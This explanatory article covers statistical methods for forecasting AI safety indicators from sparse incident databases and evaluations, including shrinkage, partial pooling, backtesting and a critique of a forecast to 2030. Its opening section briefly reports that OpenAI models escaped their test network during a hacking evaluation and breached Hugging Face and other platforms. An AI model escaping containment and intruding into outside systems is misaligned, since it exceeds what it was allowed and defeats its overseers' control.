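# Forecasting AI safety indicators from few incidents and evaluations

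## What is forecast, and how little data there is

Forecasting AI safety indicators means estimating the future values of quantities that may signal a change in the risk from artificial intelligence (AI). These indicators include yearly counts of accidents, scores on tests of hacking skill, and the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Forecasts are useful to regulators and developers because a safeguard or a law can take longer to put in place than a new model takes to reach the public. However, few of the data series go back more than ten or fifteen years, and there are usually more indicators than observations of any one indicator. Most of the forecasting methods come from economists, epidemiologists and political scientists, who have struggled with the same shortage of data for decades.

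### Incidents, evaluations and jumps

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped their closed test network during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mostly from news reports, records the whole affair as one entry, *Incident 1604*.

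The other large collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which software compiles from news around the world. It has at least five entries for the same breach. The earliest, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026), dates from 20 July and does not name the developer. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) followed on 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026) on 25 July. Two more came on 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (OECD, 2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026), which reports that five platforms were breached. These entries could reasonably be counted as one incident or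 five, and there is no agreed rule for choosing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeat of the same failure is a new incident.

A forecast of "AI incidents" is meaningless unless it names the database, because databases differ in size and in what they count. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed entry numbers up to 1697 by late September 2026, and another page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) goes up to 1719. The OECD monitor is about eleven times larger. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when the newest was dated 10 November 2026, up from about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, and the published total does not separate hazards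 from incidents. The monitor uses both categories broadly, counting Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. The AIID also accepts near misses, but it has human editors.

Reports are another unit, distinct from incidents. In January 2026 the AIID held over 5,000 reports and fewer than 1,400 incidents, according to McGregor (2026), *Funding the AIID*. Merged collections also contain duplicates. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* describes a new European register with 25,824 records from seven sources, in which several records can describe one event.

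As a time series, these data amount to only a few numbers. The AIID had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025, going by the entry numbers in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). They added 108 from November to January (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The entry numbers in between imply 109 for February to April.

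An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run under set conditions. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, uses a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software and research, to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The strongest models pass nearly all the shorter tasks, so their scores depend on these few long ones.

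Forecasters have fewer models than tasks to work with. By late 2025 METR had measured 33 models, 17 of which were the best available when they came out. That is two to three frontier models a year from 2019 to 2025, but only three of them (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) predate 2023, so the recent rate is closer to four or five. A trend fitted to the frontier therefore has only about that many data points a year, however many tasks each model was tested on.

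The last kind of data is the jump in capability, a gain much larger than the trend would give for the time elapsed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 both came out in November 2025, and on METR's original task suite the first had a time horizon of 173 minutes and the second 289. At the pace of METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, a gain of that size should take almost five months. But METR's uncertainty ranges were 81 to 411 minutes for the first model and 110 to 1,268 for the second, so it is hard to say whether a jump took place. Jumps are the rarest of the three kinds of data, because each one needs at least two well-measured frontier models and most pairs of models do not show one.

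### What an incident count measures

It is tempting to read a rising count as rising danger. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, object that a raw count from any source mixes up how much people use AI systems, how often a use ends in harm, and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. As a formula:

count ≈ exposure × harm rate × chance that a harm reaches the database

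Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The invented figures below show an incident count that doubles while the system becomes safer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 8 | × 0.8 |
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,600 | × 1.6 |
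| Share of harms that reach the database | 5% | 6.25% | × 1.25 |
| Incidents in the database | 50 | 100 | × 2 |

The harm rate fell by a fifth, but the number of people harmed rose by 60%. From this table, a hospital planner would correctly conclude that the problem had grown, while a product engineer would correctly conclude that the product had become safer. The count alone supports neither conclusion, because three unknown quantities can't be determined from one observed number.

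The formula uses "≈" because an entry does not always represent exactly one harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one death, and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations because a few were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the recorded harm rose at least five-thousandfold, but much of the second increase comes from OpenAI having published a figure.

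They propose comparing trends instead of levels. If a database catches 5% of harms in both years, dividing the second year's count by the first cancels the 5%, so the catch rate doesn't need to be known. The resulting ratio is the growth of exposure times the growth of the harm rate, and an outside estimate of exposure can separate the two. They advise giving no estimate for a quantity whose plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

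The assumption that a constant share of incidents gets reported is weak. New AIID entries rose from 109 to 148 in mid-2026 partly because one editor, Atherton, noticed manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and then worked backward through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Media attention also changes. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to attract more coverage, as one would expect if AI news overall grew faster than news about AI failures. Official reporting will not solve this problem soon, because the relevant US state laws require no public disclosure and EU rules do not require authorities to pool or publish the reports they receive.

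### More indicators than observations

One database can yield many indicators. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* rates every AIID incident on 13 types of harm with five levels of severity each, which makes 65 possible series before any split by country or company. The same group's risk classification has 24 subdomains. If 362 incidents are spread over 24 subdomains and four quarters, the average cell holds fewer than four, and chance alone moves a count that small up or down by about two.

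With that many series, some will trend by luck. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that two subdomains, fraud and false information, have taken a larger share of incidents every year since 2022. Four yearly values in random order have a 1 in 24 chance (1/4!) of rising every year, so among 24 subdomains with no trend, about one should do so. A four-year rise picked out of 24 series is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The growth in fraud is still probably real, given that tools for generating video, voice and images now figure in about half of all reported incidents.

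Regression makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst predicts next quarter's incident count by multiplying each indicator by a weight and adding the results. There are two indicators and data from only one past quarter, when indicator A was 2, indicator B was 1, and the count was 10. Weights of 5 and 0 fit perfectly, as do 0 and 10, or 4 and 2. If A rises to 3 next quarter and B stays at 1, these three sets of weights predict 15, 10 and 14, and the past data give no reason to prefer any of them.

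With 20 indicators and eight quarterly observations, there are eight equations in 20 unknowns. Unless some quarters duplicate others, infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly, because at least 12 dimensions are left undetermined. The fit would be just as perfect if the analyst replaced the incident counts with random numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can predict the next quarter. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which the model fits the noise in past data along with any signal.

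A forecast that uses only the best of the 20 indicators can still be fitted to noise. With eight observations, a correlation above 0.71 or below −0.71 passes the usual 5% significance test. If all 20 indicators are independent noise, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Statisticians describe what goes wrong by splitting a forecast's expected squared error into parts. Let the outcome *y* equal some true function *f*(*x*) of the indicators plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². The analyst estimates the function from one sample of data and gets *f̂*(*x*); a different sample would have given a different estimate. Averaged over all the samples that might have turned up,

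E[(*y* − *f̂*(*x*))²] = (E[*f̂*(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + Var(*f̂*(*x*)) + σ²

The first term is the squared bias, where bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth. It is large when the model is too simple or pushes estimates in the wrong direction. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate would change with another sample of data. The third is noise that no method can remove. The cross terms vanish because the new outcome's noise averages zero and is independent of the old data.

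In ordinary regression, the variance term averaged over the observed data points is σ² × *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of weights and *n* the number of observations. With eight quarters of data, this term is σ²/4 for two weights and σ² for eight, when the fit passes through every point. It is larger still for a new quarter unlike the earlier ones. With short records, variance is usually the main source of forecast error, and two families of methods reduce it but add some bias.

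Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate toward a common or prior value. If the estimate for one risk category has a variance of 16, and the analyst moves it halfway toward the average of all categories, treating that average as known, the variance falls to 4. The move also adds bias. If the category's true value lies 3 units from the average, the bias is 1.5 and its square is 2.25, so the expected squared error drops from 16 to 6.25, leaving irreducible noise aside. If the true value lies 10 units away, the squared bias is 25 and the expected squared error rises to 29. Because the benefit depends on how far the estimate is pulled, good methods work out that amount from the data, pulling hardest where a category has few observations.

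Dimension reduction replaces many correlated indicators with a few summary variables and weights only those. Reducing 20 indicators to two summaries leaves two weights to estimate, which eight quarters of data can just about support. The bias comes from what the summaries leave out. An indicator that gives early warning but moves differently from the rest may be missing from them entirely. The summaries may also pick up changes in how incidents are recorded. All 65 harm series above come from one database and tend to rise together when its editors have a busy quarter, so the summary that captures most of their common movement may track the editors' workload.

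### Scoring a forecast

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a method will forecast well, so forecasters test it with a backtest. They fit the method only on the data available at some past date, forecast the next period and compare the forecast with what happened. In a rolling backtest, they then move the date forward one period and repeat. Eight quarters of data give four scored forecasts if the first four quarters are used for the initial fit.

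Incident databases make it hard to meet the condition "available at some past date", because their counts for past years can change. The AI Incident Database's (AIID's) counts keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The total for 2025 was 346 in Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) and 362 in the later AI Index, probably because editors went on adding events from that year. Some events are added years late. The roundup for early 2026 from the AI Incident Database (2026) includes manipulated videos from 2023, and an entry from September 2026 is based on a 2022 news story. A backtest that begins in January 2026 and uses the figure of 362 has leakage, since the model gets information that nobody had at the time.

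A forecast's score also needs to be compared with that of a baseline, a simple forecast such as "the same growth as last year". Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, put the growth in reported AIID incidents at 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Applying that rate to the 233 incidents of 2024 gives a forecast of about 350 for 2025. This falls between the two published totals, so a model with 20 indicators would have had very little room to do better. The test is not a clean backtest, because the 50% comes from figures published a year later.

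The usual score for count forecasts is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in either direction. The AIID added 101, 108, 109 and 148 entries in four successive quarters. The baseline "same as last quarter" misses by 7, 1 and 39, a mean absolute error of 15.7. Most of that error comes from the summer of 2026, so a ranking of methods on this series would depend mostly on which ones happened to guess high for that quarter.

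Forecasts of yes-or-no events are probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both scores. They differ most on rare events. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and it occurs, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and at a 0.01% chance it is still just under 1. The log penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 between those two forecasts, and it is infinite for a forecast of zero. The log score is therefore more informative for rare and severe harms, though one surprise can dominate a forecaster's average score.

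Many forecasts are intervals, and coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside them. For 80% intervals, coverage should be close to 80%. With only 20 outcomes, a forecaster whose 80% intervals are exactly right would still have 13 or fewer land inside about one time in eleven, assuming the outcomes are independent. Coverage would then be 65% or lower, which looks like overconfidence. At one forecast a quarter, 20 outcomes take five years to collect.

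## Yearly incident counts in seven risk categories

The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts incidents into seven broad domains, from discrimination to AI system failures. Splitting the AIID's yearly totals among them leaves some very small counts. Incidents of socioeconomic harm fell from 5 in 2023 to 4 in 2024, while incidents involving malicious actors rose from 39 to 83. A forecaster who extends each trend separately will predict a further fall of a fifth in the first category and another doubling in the second. Shrinkage usually predicts better than extending each trend separately, and the theory behind it dates to a surprising proof from the 1950s.

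### Why separate estimates lose

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate *k* unknown quantities and has one measurement of each, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same known variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that with three or more quantities, another method has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are. With one or two quantities, no such method exists. Willard James and Stein published a formula in 1961:

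estimate of quantity *i* = (1 − (*k* − 2)σ²/*S*) × *x*ᵢ, where *S* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₖ²

The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor, usually between 0 and 1, which pulls them all toward zero. If *S* is so small that the factor would be negative, analysts set the factor to zero. The quantities do not have to be related.

The pull helps because noise spreads measurements out. The square of a measurement is on average the square of the true value plus σ², so *S* is on average too large by *k*σ². A large *S* means that most of the spread is real, and the factor stays near 1. If *S* is close to *k*σ², most of the spread is probably noise, and the factor drops toward zero. The expected total squared error is

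*k*σ² − (*k* − 2)²σ⁴ × E[1/*S*]

where *k*σ² is the error of the separate estimates. The second term is the gain, which is positive whenever *k* is at least 3. With seven quantities whose true values are all zero, the error falls from 7σ² to 2σ². With true values far from zero the gain is tiny, but it never becomes a loss.

This guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for a quantity that differs from the rest can get worse as long as the others improve enough to make up for it. Zero is an arbitrary target, so analysts usually shrink toward the average of the measurements. That version replaces *k* − 2 with *k* − 3 and needs at least four quantities.

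Bradley Efron and Carl Morris describe a test of shrinkage on baseball in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). They took 18 major-league players' batting averages (hits divided by times at bat) after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and used them to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The formula kept 21% of each player's distance from the overall average of .265, so Roberto Clemente's .400 became .294 and Max Alvis's .156 became .242. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022 and gave a closer prediction for 16 of the 18 players. Clemente, the best hitter, went on to hit .346, so his shrunken figure was about as far below his later average as his early figure was above it.

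Shrinkage also improves regression, where the unknown quantities are the weights on the indicators. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Dicker, 2011) compares ordinary regression with a James-Stein version that divides every ordinary weight by the same number. For normally distributed data and the best choice of that number, the James-Stein version predicts new observations better. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, does at least as well as the James-Stein version if the analyst knows how the indicators vary together. But when many indicators each matter a little, and their number grows ever larger relative to the number of observations, neither James-Stein nor ridge regression does better than setting all the weights to zero.

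### Partial pooling for counts

Incident counts violate the assumption of equal variances. In the simplest model of counts, the Poisson distribution, events occur independently at a steady rate and the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation is then 50% of the mean for a category that averages 4 incidents a year, and about 11% for one that averages 83. Estimates for small categories should therefore move further toward the average than estimates for large ones.

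The gamma-Poisson model does this. It assumes that each category has its own underlying rate, and that these rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, with mean *a*/*b*. If a category has *y* incidents in *t* months, the best estimate of its monthly rate is

(*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *t*)

This is the rate the category would have if it had *a* extra incidents over *b* extra months. If *a* = 6 and *b* = 3, the average category has two incidents a month. A new category with 8 incidents in its only month gets an estimate of 14/4 = 3.5 a month. An older one with 96 incidents in 12 months also has a raw rate of 8, but its estimate is 102/15 = 6.8. The weight on a category's own record is *t*/(*b* + *t*), which is 25% for the first and 80% for the second.

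In empirical Bayes, analysts estimate the prior's parameters, *a* and *b*, from the categories' own data. The resulting estimates are partially pooled, meaning that each one combines the category's own record with the average of all the categories.

The same assumptions lead to the negative binomial distribution. If rates follow a gamma distribution with shape *a*, counts over equal periods with mean μ have a variance of μ + μ²/*a*, instead of the Poisson's μ. Forecasters often use the negative binomial for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows.

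### The growth of seven categories

To forecast 2025, an analyst needs the growth of each category from 2023 to 2024, and both years' counts are noisy. Taking the logarithm of the growth ratio puts a doubling and a halving at the same distance from no change. If the 2023 and 2024 counts are *x* and *y*, the sampling variance of log(*y*/*x*) is about 1/*x* + 1/*y*. For malicious actors this is 1/39 + 1/83 = 0.038, so the measured growth ratio of 2.13 has a 95% range of about 1.45 to 3.11. For socioeconomic harm the variance is 0.45 and the range runs from 0.21 to 2.98, or from a 79% fall to almost a tripling.

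The variance of true log growth between categories, τ², can be estimated with a method that Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird developed for combining medical trials. Weighting each category's log growth by one over its sampling variance gives an average of 0.359. Dividing each category's squared distance from this average by the category's sampling variance and adding up the results gives 7.54. If all seven categories had the same true growth, this sum would average 6, and the excess of 1.54 translates into τ² = 0.023.

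Each category's estimate is then a weighted average of its own log growth and the pooled value, with a weight of τ²/(τ² + the category's sampling variance) on its own log growth. The pooled value, recalculated to allow for τ², is 0.330, which is a growth factor of 1.39.

| Category | 2023 | 2024 | Own growth | Weight on own growth | Growth after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 19 | 26 | 1.37 | 20% | 1.39 |
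| Privacy and security | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 13% | 1.31 |
| Misinformation | 31 | 40 | 1.29 | 28% | 1.36 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 39 | 83 | 2.13 | 37% | 1.63 |
| Human-computer interaction | 7 | 10 | 1.43 | 8% | 1.39 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 5% | 1.35 |
| AI system safety and failures | 34 | 40 | 1.18 | 29% | 1.32 |

The growth estimate for socioeconomic harm moves almost all the way to the pooled value, because 5 and 4 incidents contain hardly any information about growth. The estimate for malicious actors moves a little over halfway on the log scale. Pooling is especially useful for forecasts that extend a trend, because chance variation in the latest count affects both the starting level and the growth rate. Extending the raw growth for malicious actors gives 83 × 83/39 = 177 incidents for 2025, while the pooled forecast is 135. If chance had inflated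 the 2024 count by 10%, it would have inflated the raw forecast by 21%.

### When pooling misleads

The estimate of τ² is fragile. Seven categories with the same true growth would produce a sum of 7.54 or more about 27% of the time, so the data are compatible with no real differences. The calculation also assumes Poisson noise, but incidents reach the AIID in clusters, for example when an editor works through one country's press. If clustering made the true variances twice as large as assumed, the sum would drop to 3.8, the estimate of τ² would be zero, and all seven categories would get the same growth of 1.43.

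However, the counts are also consistent with the same growth rate in every category except malicious actors. The other six categories together went from 110 incidents to 132, a growth factor of exactly 1.20, and their individual growth rates differ less than expected by chance. All the evidence for differences between categories therefore comes from malicious actors, whose log growth is about 2.5 standard errors above that of the rest. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because any of the seven could have stood out, and the chance of a gap this large in at least one would be roughly 9% if all had the same underlying growth rate.

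If malicious use really doubled while the other six categories each grew by a fifth, pooling underestimates growth in malicious use and overestimates it in the others. The model assumes that growth rates follow a bell curve on the log scale, and one category far from a tight group of six does not fit that assumption.

Evidence from other years supports this second explanation. Fraud's share of incidents rose steadily, and the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share caused intentionally also rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to AI systems' lack of capability or robustness fell. An analyst who trusts these trends could pool intentional and accidental harms separately. This is reasonable if the analyst chooses the groups for reasons other than the counts being forecast, but otherwise it is another way to fit noise.

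The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigns them. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. Even a good classifier can distort a small category. If it moved one in twenty of the malicious incidents of 2024 into socioeconomic harm, the socioeconomic count for that year would double. The table above, from an earlier labelling of the same database, has socioeconomic counts of five and four, but a version of the tracker published by the MIT AI Risk Repository has no more than three in any year.

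The 2025 total provides a rough test of the pooled forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The seven counts in the table total only 215 for 2024, probably because they leave out incidents without a category label, so it is fairer to compare growth rates than totals. Extending each category's own trend gives a 2025 total of 339, an increase of 58%. Partial pooling gives 314, an increase of 46%. The second story, with growth factors of 1.20 for six categories and 2.13 for malicious actors, gives 335, an increase of 56%.

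Shrinkage therefore did worse than separate estimates on the total, probably because its forecast for the malicious actors category was too low. A Cybernews analysis reported by Voice&Data found 132 cases of fraud among the 346 incidents then recorded for 2025. The malicious actors category is mostly fraud but also includes political manipulation and cyberattacks, so its true count was probably above the pooled forecast of 135. This does not contradict Stein's result, which concerns squared error summed over all the quantities and averaged over many samples. A proper test would compare all seven forecasts with 2025 counts labelled in the same way as the 2023 and 2024 counts.

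### A forecast to 2030

In November 2025, a team at a forecasting hackathon hosted by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, built a much more elaborate model of the same seven categories. It won first place among more than 35 entries, and the team published a follow-up in January 2026. They mainly concluded that recorded incidents could rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030.

The model first forecasts the yearly total with a Poisson regression, in which the logarithm of the expected count is a straight line in time. A straight line on a log scale means growth by a constant factor each year. The team let the slope change in 2021:

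log(expected count in year *t*) = α + β*t* + γ × max(0, *t* − 2021)

The last term is zero up to 2021, so yearly log growth is β until then and β + γ afterwards. The full version also has a flexible curve with a few bends, a penalty on large coefficients, and extra weight on recent years. A smoothing step then removes any dips, and the total is not allowed to fall in the first forecast year.

A second regression, a multinomial logistic one, divides the total among the categories. It estimates each category's share over time, with the shares adding up to 100%, and gives extra weight to categories whose share has recently surged. The team then blends these estimates with historical averages and with equal shares of one-seventh each. The averages and equal shares count for more the further ahead the forecast goes.

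The team simulated many possible futures to calculate the prediction intervals. Each run redraws the regression's errors, adds random growth from a negative binomial process, and draws a random set of category shares. No category's count may decline during a run. The prediction interval is the middle 90% of the simulated totals, which for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents.

| Category | 2024 count | 2025 from own growth | 2025 from partial pooling | 2025, hackathon model | 2030, hackathon model |
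|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 36 | 36 | 37 | 181 |
| Privacy and security | 12 | 10 | 16 | 30 | 123 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 419 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 83 | 177 | 135 | 76 | 691 |
| Human-computer interaction | 10 | 14 | 14 | 30 | 190 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 82 |
| AI system safety and failures | 40 | 47 | 53 | 42 | 206 |
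| Total | 215 | 339 | 314 | 302 | 1,902 |

The hackathon figures are medians of the simulations, so the categories do not add up exactly to the total.

A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same total as the model. Incidents grew by 44% from 2023 to 2024, from 149 to 215. If they kept growing at that rate for six more years, there would be 1,941 incidents in 2030, which is within about 2% of the model's median.

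The "6 to 11 times" figure comes from dividing the two ends of the 2030 interval by 215. The team describes 215 as the 2025 figure after adjusting for an incomplete year, but their table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median for 2025. Dividing by 302 instead gives an increase of about 4 to 8 times. They also call the lower end a best case, though a 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance of a lower outcome.

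### What the backtest supports

The team backtested the model on 2022, 2023 and 2024, fitting it each time on the earlier years. They compared it with a baseline that multiplies the average of the last three years by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
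| Mean absolute error | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The baseline was closer than the model in two of the three years. Without 2024, the baseline's mean absolute error would be 12 and the model's 18. The team acknowledges that the model's advantage comes from 2024 and argues that a model matters most when incidents surge. That is a fair reason to prefer the model, but one surge is very little evidence that it will predict the next one.

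The baseline, which multiplies the average of the last three years by 1.5, is also weak by construction. If incidents grow by 50% every year, that average is only about 70% of the latest count, so the baseline predicts growth of just 6%. A fairer baseline would assume that the previous year's growth rate repeats. For 2024 this gives 149 × 149/98 = 227, an error of 12, almost the same as the model's error of 11.

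The team set the change of slope at 2021 after seeing a marked increase in incidents from around that year, so knowledge of the later data also leaked into every backtest. The extra term could not have helped the 2022 forecast, because it is zero in every year up to 2021 and those years contain no information about γ.

A more serious problem is that the team adjusted the intervals until they covered the known outcomes. In 2023 the model missed by 29 incidents, while Poisson noise around a forecast of 120 has a standard deviation of only 11, so the team added a further source of uncertainty and tuned its size. With a setting near 0.60 the intervals missed 2023, and with 0.686 they covered all three years. The team reported this as 100% coverage and described the intervals as well calibrated, but any interval will cover three known outcomes if it is made wide enough.

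Even on new data, three hits out of three would prove little. Intervals that cover the true value only 37% of the time would still produce three hits about once in 20 attempts, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05, and intervals with exactly 90% coverage would do so 73% of the time.

The backtest doesn't show how accurate the 2030 forecast is, because each test covers only one year ahead. The total would have to grow by an average of 34% to 51% a year for six years to fall within the 2030 interval of 1,250 to 2,500 incidents. That is a narrow range for a series that grew by 52% in 2023 and 44% in 2024. The upper end of the interval is only 31% above its median, while the 2023 outcome was 24% above a one-year forecast.

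The rule against falling totals narrows the intervals further because it excludes any lasting decline. Excluding a decline would be questionable even if the totals measured actual harm, and it's more questionable for a database that depends on a small staff. The team notes that one person compiled half of the reports. If that person left, the count could fall while harm kept rising. The team also expects incidents to level off once AI is fully adopted, but in their model growth continues indefinitely.

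### How the forecast has done so far

The model's median forecast for 2025 was 302, which is 17% below the 362 that Stanford HAI reports. Part of the gap comes from the smaller set of incidents used to fit the model. Scaling the forecast up by 233/215 to correct for this gives 327, which is still 10% too low.

The final figure for 2025 will be higher than 362. Of the first 122 entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, 37 are dated 2025 and 72 are dated 2026. If none of the 37 were in Stanford's count, the total for 2025 has already reached about 399, and the original forecast is 24% below that. The team adjusted for the incomplete year using typical monthly patterns, which do not allow for incidents added to the database many months late. For future versions, they proposed a better method that would use weekly copies of the database since March 2021 to measure how long incidents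 take to appear. If 80% of a year's incidents were usually in the database by a certain date, dividing the count on that date by 0.8 would estimate the final total.

The model's median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents. The AI Incident Database numbers its entries in the order editors add them, so the number of incidents that happened in 2026 has to be estimated. Atherton's winter roundup ended at Incident 1361, and the database had reached Incident 1697 by 21 September. If the share of these 336 entries dated 2026 is the same as in the summer roundup, about 200 of them happened this year, plus any 2026 incidents that editors had already added in January. Booth reports that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October 2025. The pace of 2026 therefore looks similar to that of 2025, and late additions could still bring the total to 438.

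The category forecasts look weaker than the forecast of the total. The model's median for malicious actors in 2025 is 76, below the 83 recorded for 2024, while Cybernews found 132 cases of fraud alone. The three smallest categories jump, with socioeconomic harm going from 4 to 20. Blending with equal shares lowers large categories and raises small ones, which may explain part of this. The blending is a form of shrinkage, but the data don't support equal shares as a target, since the categories have never been close to equal in size. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because the blend grows stronger with time, yet malicious actors' share of the total rises from 25% in 2025 to 36% in 2030.

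The team recommended that policymakers prioritise misuse, misinformation and system safety as the fastest-growing areas. Their table supports this for the first two. System safety is projected to grow about 5-fold from 2025 to 2030, while human-computer interaction grows 6-fold. In absolute numbers, system safety rises only slightly more, by 164 incidents against 160. The published backtest scores only the totals, and the baseline isn't broken down by category, so there is no evidence that this ranking is better than one based on the 2024 counts.

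### Shorter and burstier series

This problem is even harder for security researchers who forecast attention to a newly discovered software flaw. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) tried to predict how often a flaw would appear in public discussions, attack code and scanning tools. They often had only 10 to 30 days of data per flaw, with many zeros and a few sudden spikes.

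Bonhomme and Dulaunoy began with SARIMAX, a standard time-series method that predicts each value from earlier values, earlier errors, seasonal patterns and outside variables. Their outside variable was a severity score that a language model produced from the flaw's description. On such short records, SARIMAX sometimes predicted negative numbers of sightings, and its intervals often spanned several orders of magnitude. Taking logarithms helped somewhat. The severity score added little because it hardly changes after a flaw is published, so there is almost no variation from which to estimate its effect. They say the method needs 50 to 100 observations, several times the number of yearly totals in the AIID.

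Poisson regression was steadier and cannot produce negative forecasts, but it also predicted that bursts would continue when they were about to end. For one flaw, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy removed all the data after 1 November 2025 and compared the forecast with what followed. The model predicted too many sightings. An exponential decay curve would have suited that flaw better, since attention to it was already fading. A logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, suited other flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suggest choosing the curve based on whether recent sightings are rising or falling.

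The evidence is thin, with plots for only three flaws and no error scores. Still, the overprediction follows from the form of the model. A Poisson regression with a straight line in time can only grow or shrink at a constant rate, so it will miss a turning point however well it handles the noise in the counts. The hackathon model has the same limitation, since nothing in its equation for the total predicts when growth in AI incidents will slow down.

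## Self-driving cars and deepfakes: reported incidents against real rates

Forecasts of yearly incident totals extend a count, but we don't know how that count relates to actual harm. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those company reports with the self-driving incidents in the AIID. They then applied similar methods to deepfakes (fake videos, images or voices made with AI), which have no official record.

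### From counts to phases

The approach comes from disease surveillance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies could not count infections accurately, so they declared phases such as acceleration or decline and set different measures for each. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for a type of AI incident: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means that incidents persist at a steady level.

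They first correct for reporting delay. Counts for the latest months in a database are too low because some incidents have not been added yet. The hackathon team proposed the same correction, called nowcasting, for yearly totals, but here it is applied to single months. For deepfakes since 2021, 97.7% of incidents are added within four months, so only the last four months need correcting, and the correction never exceeds five times the raw count. For cars, the average delay is 170 days and the correction covers the last six months. At a US government workshop in May 2026, co-author McGregor called for more such measures in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*.

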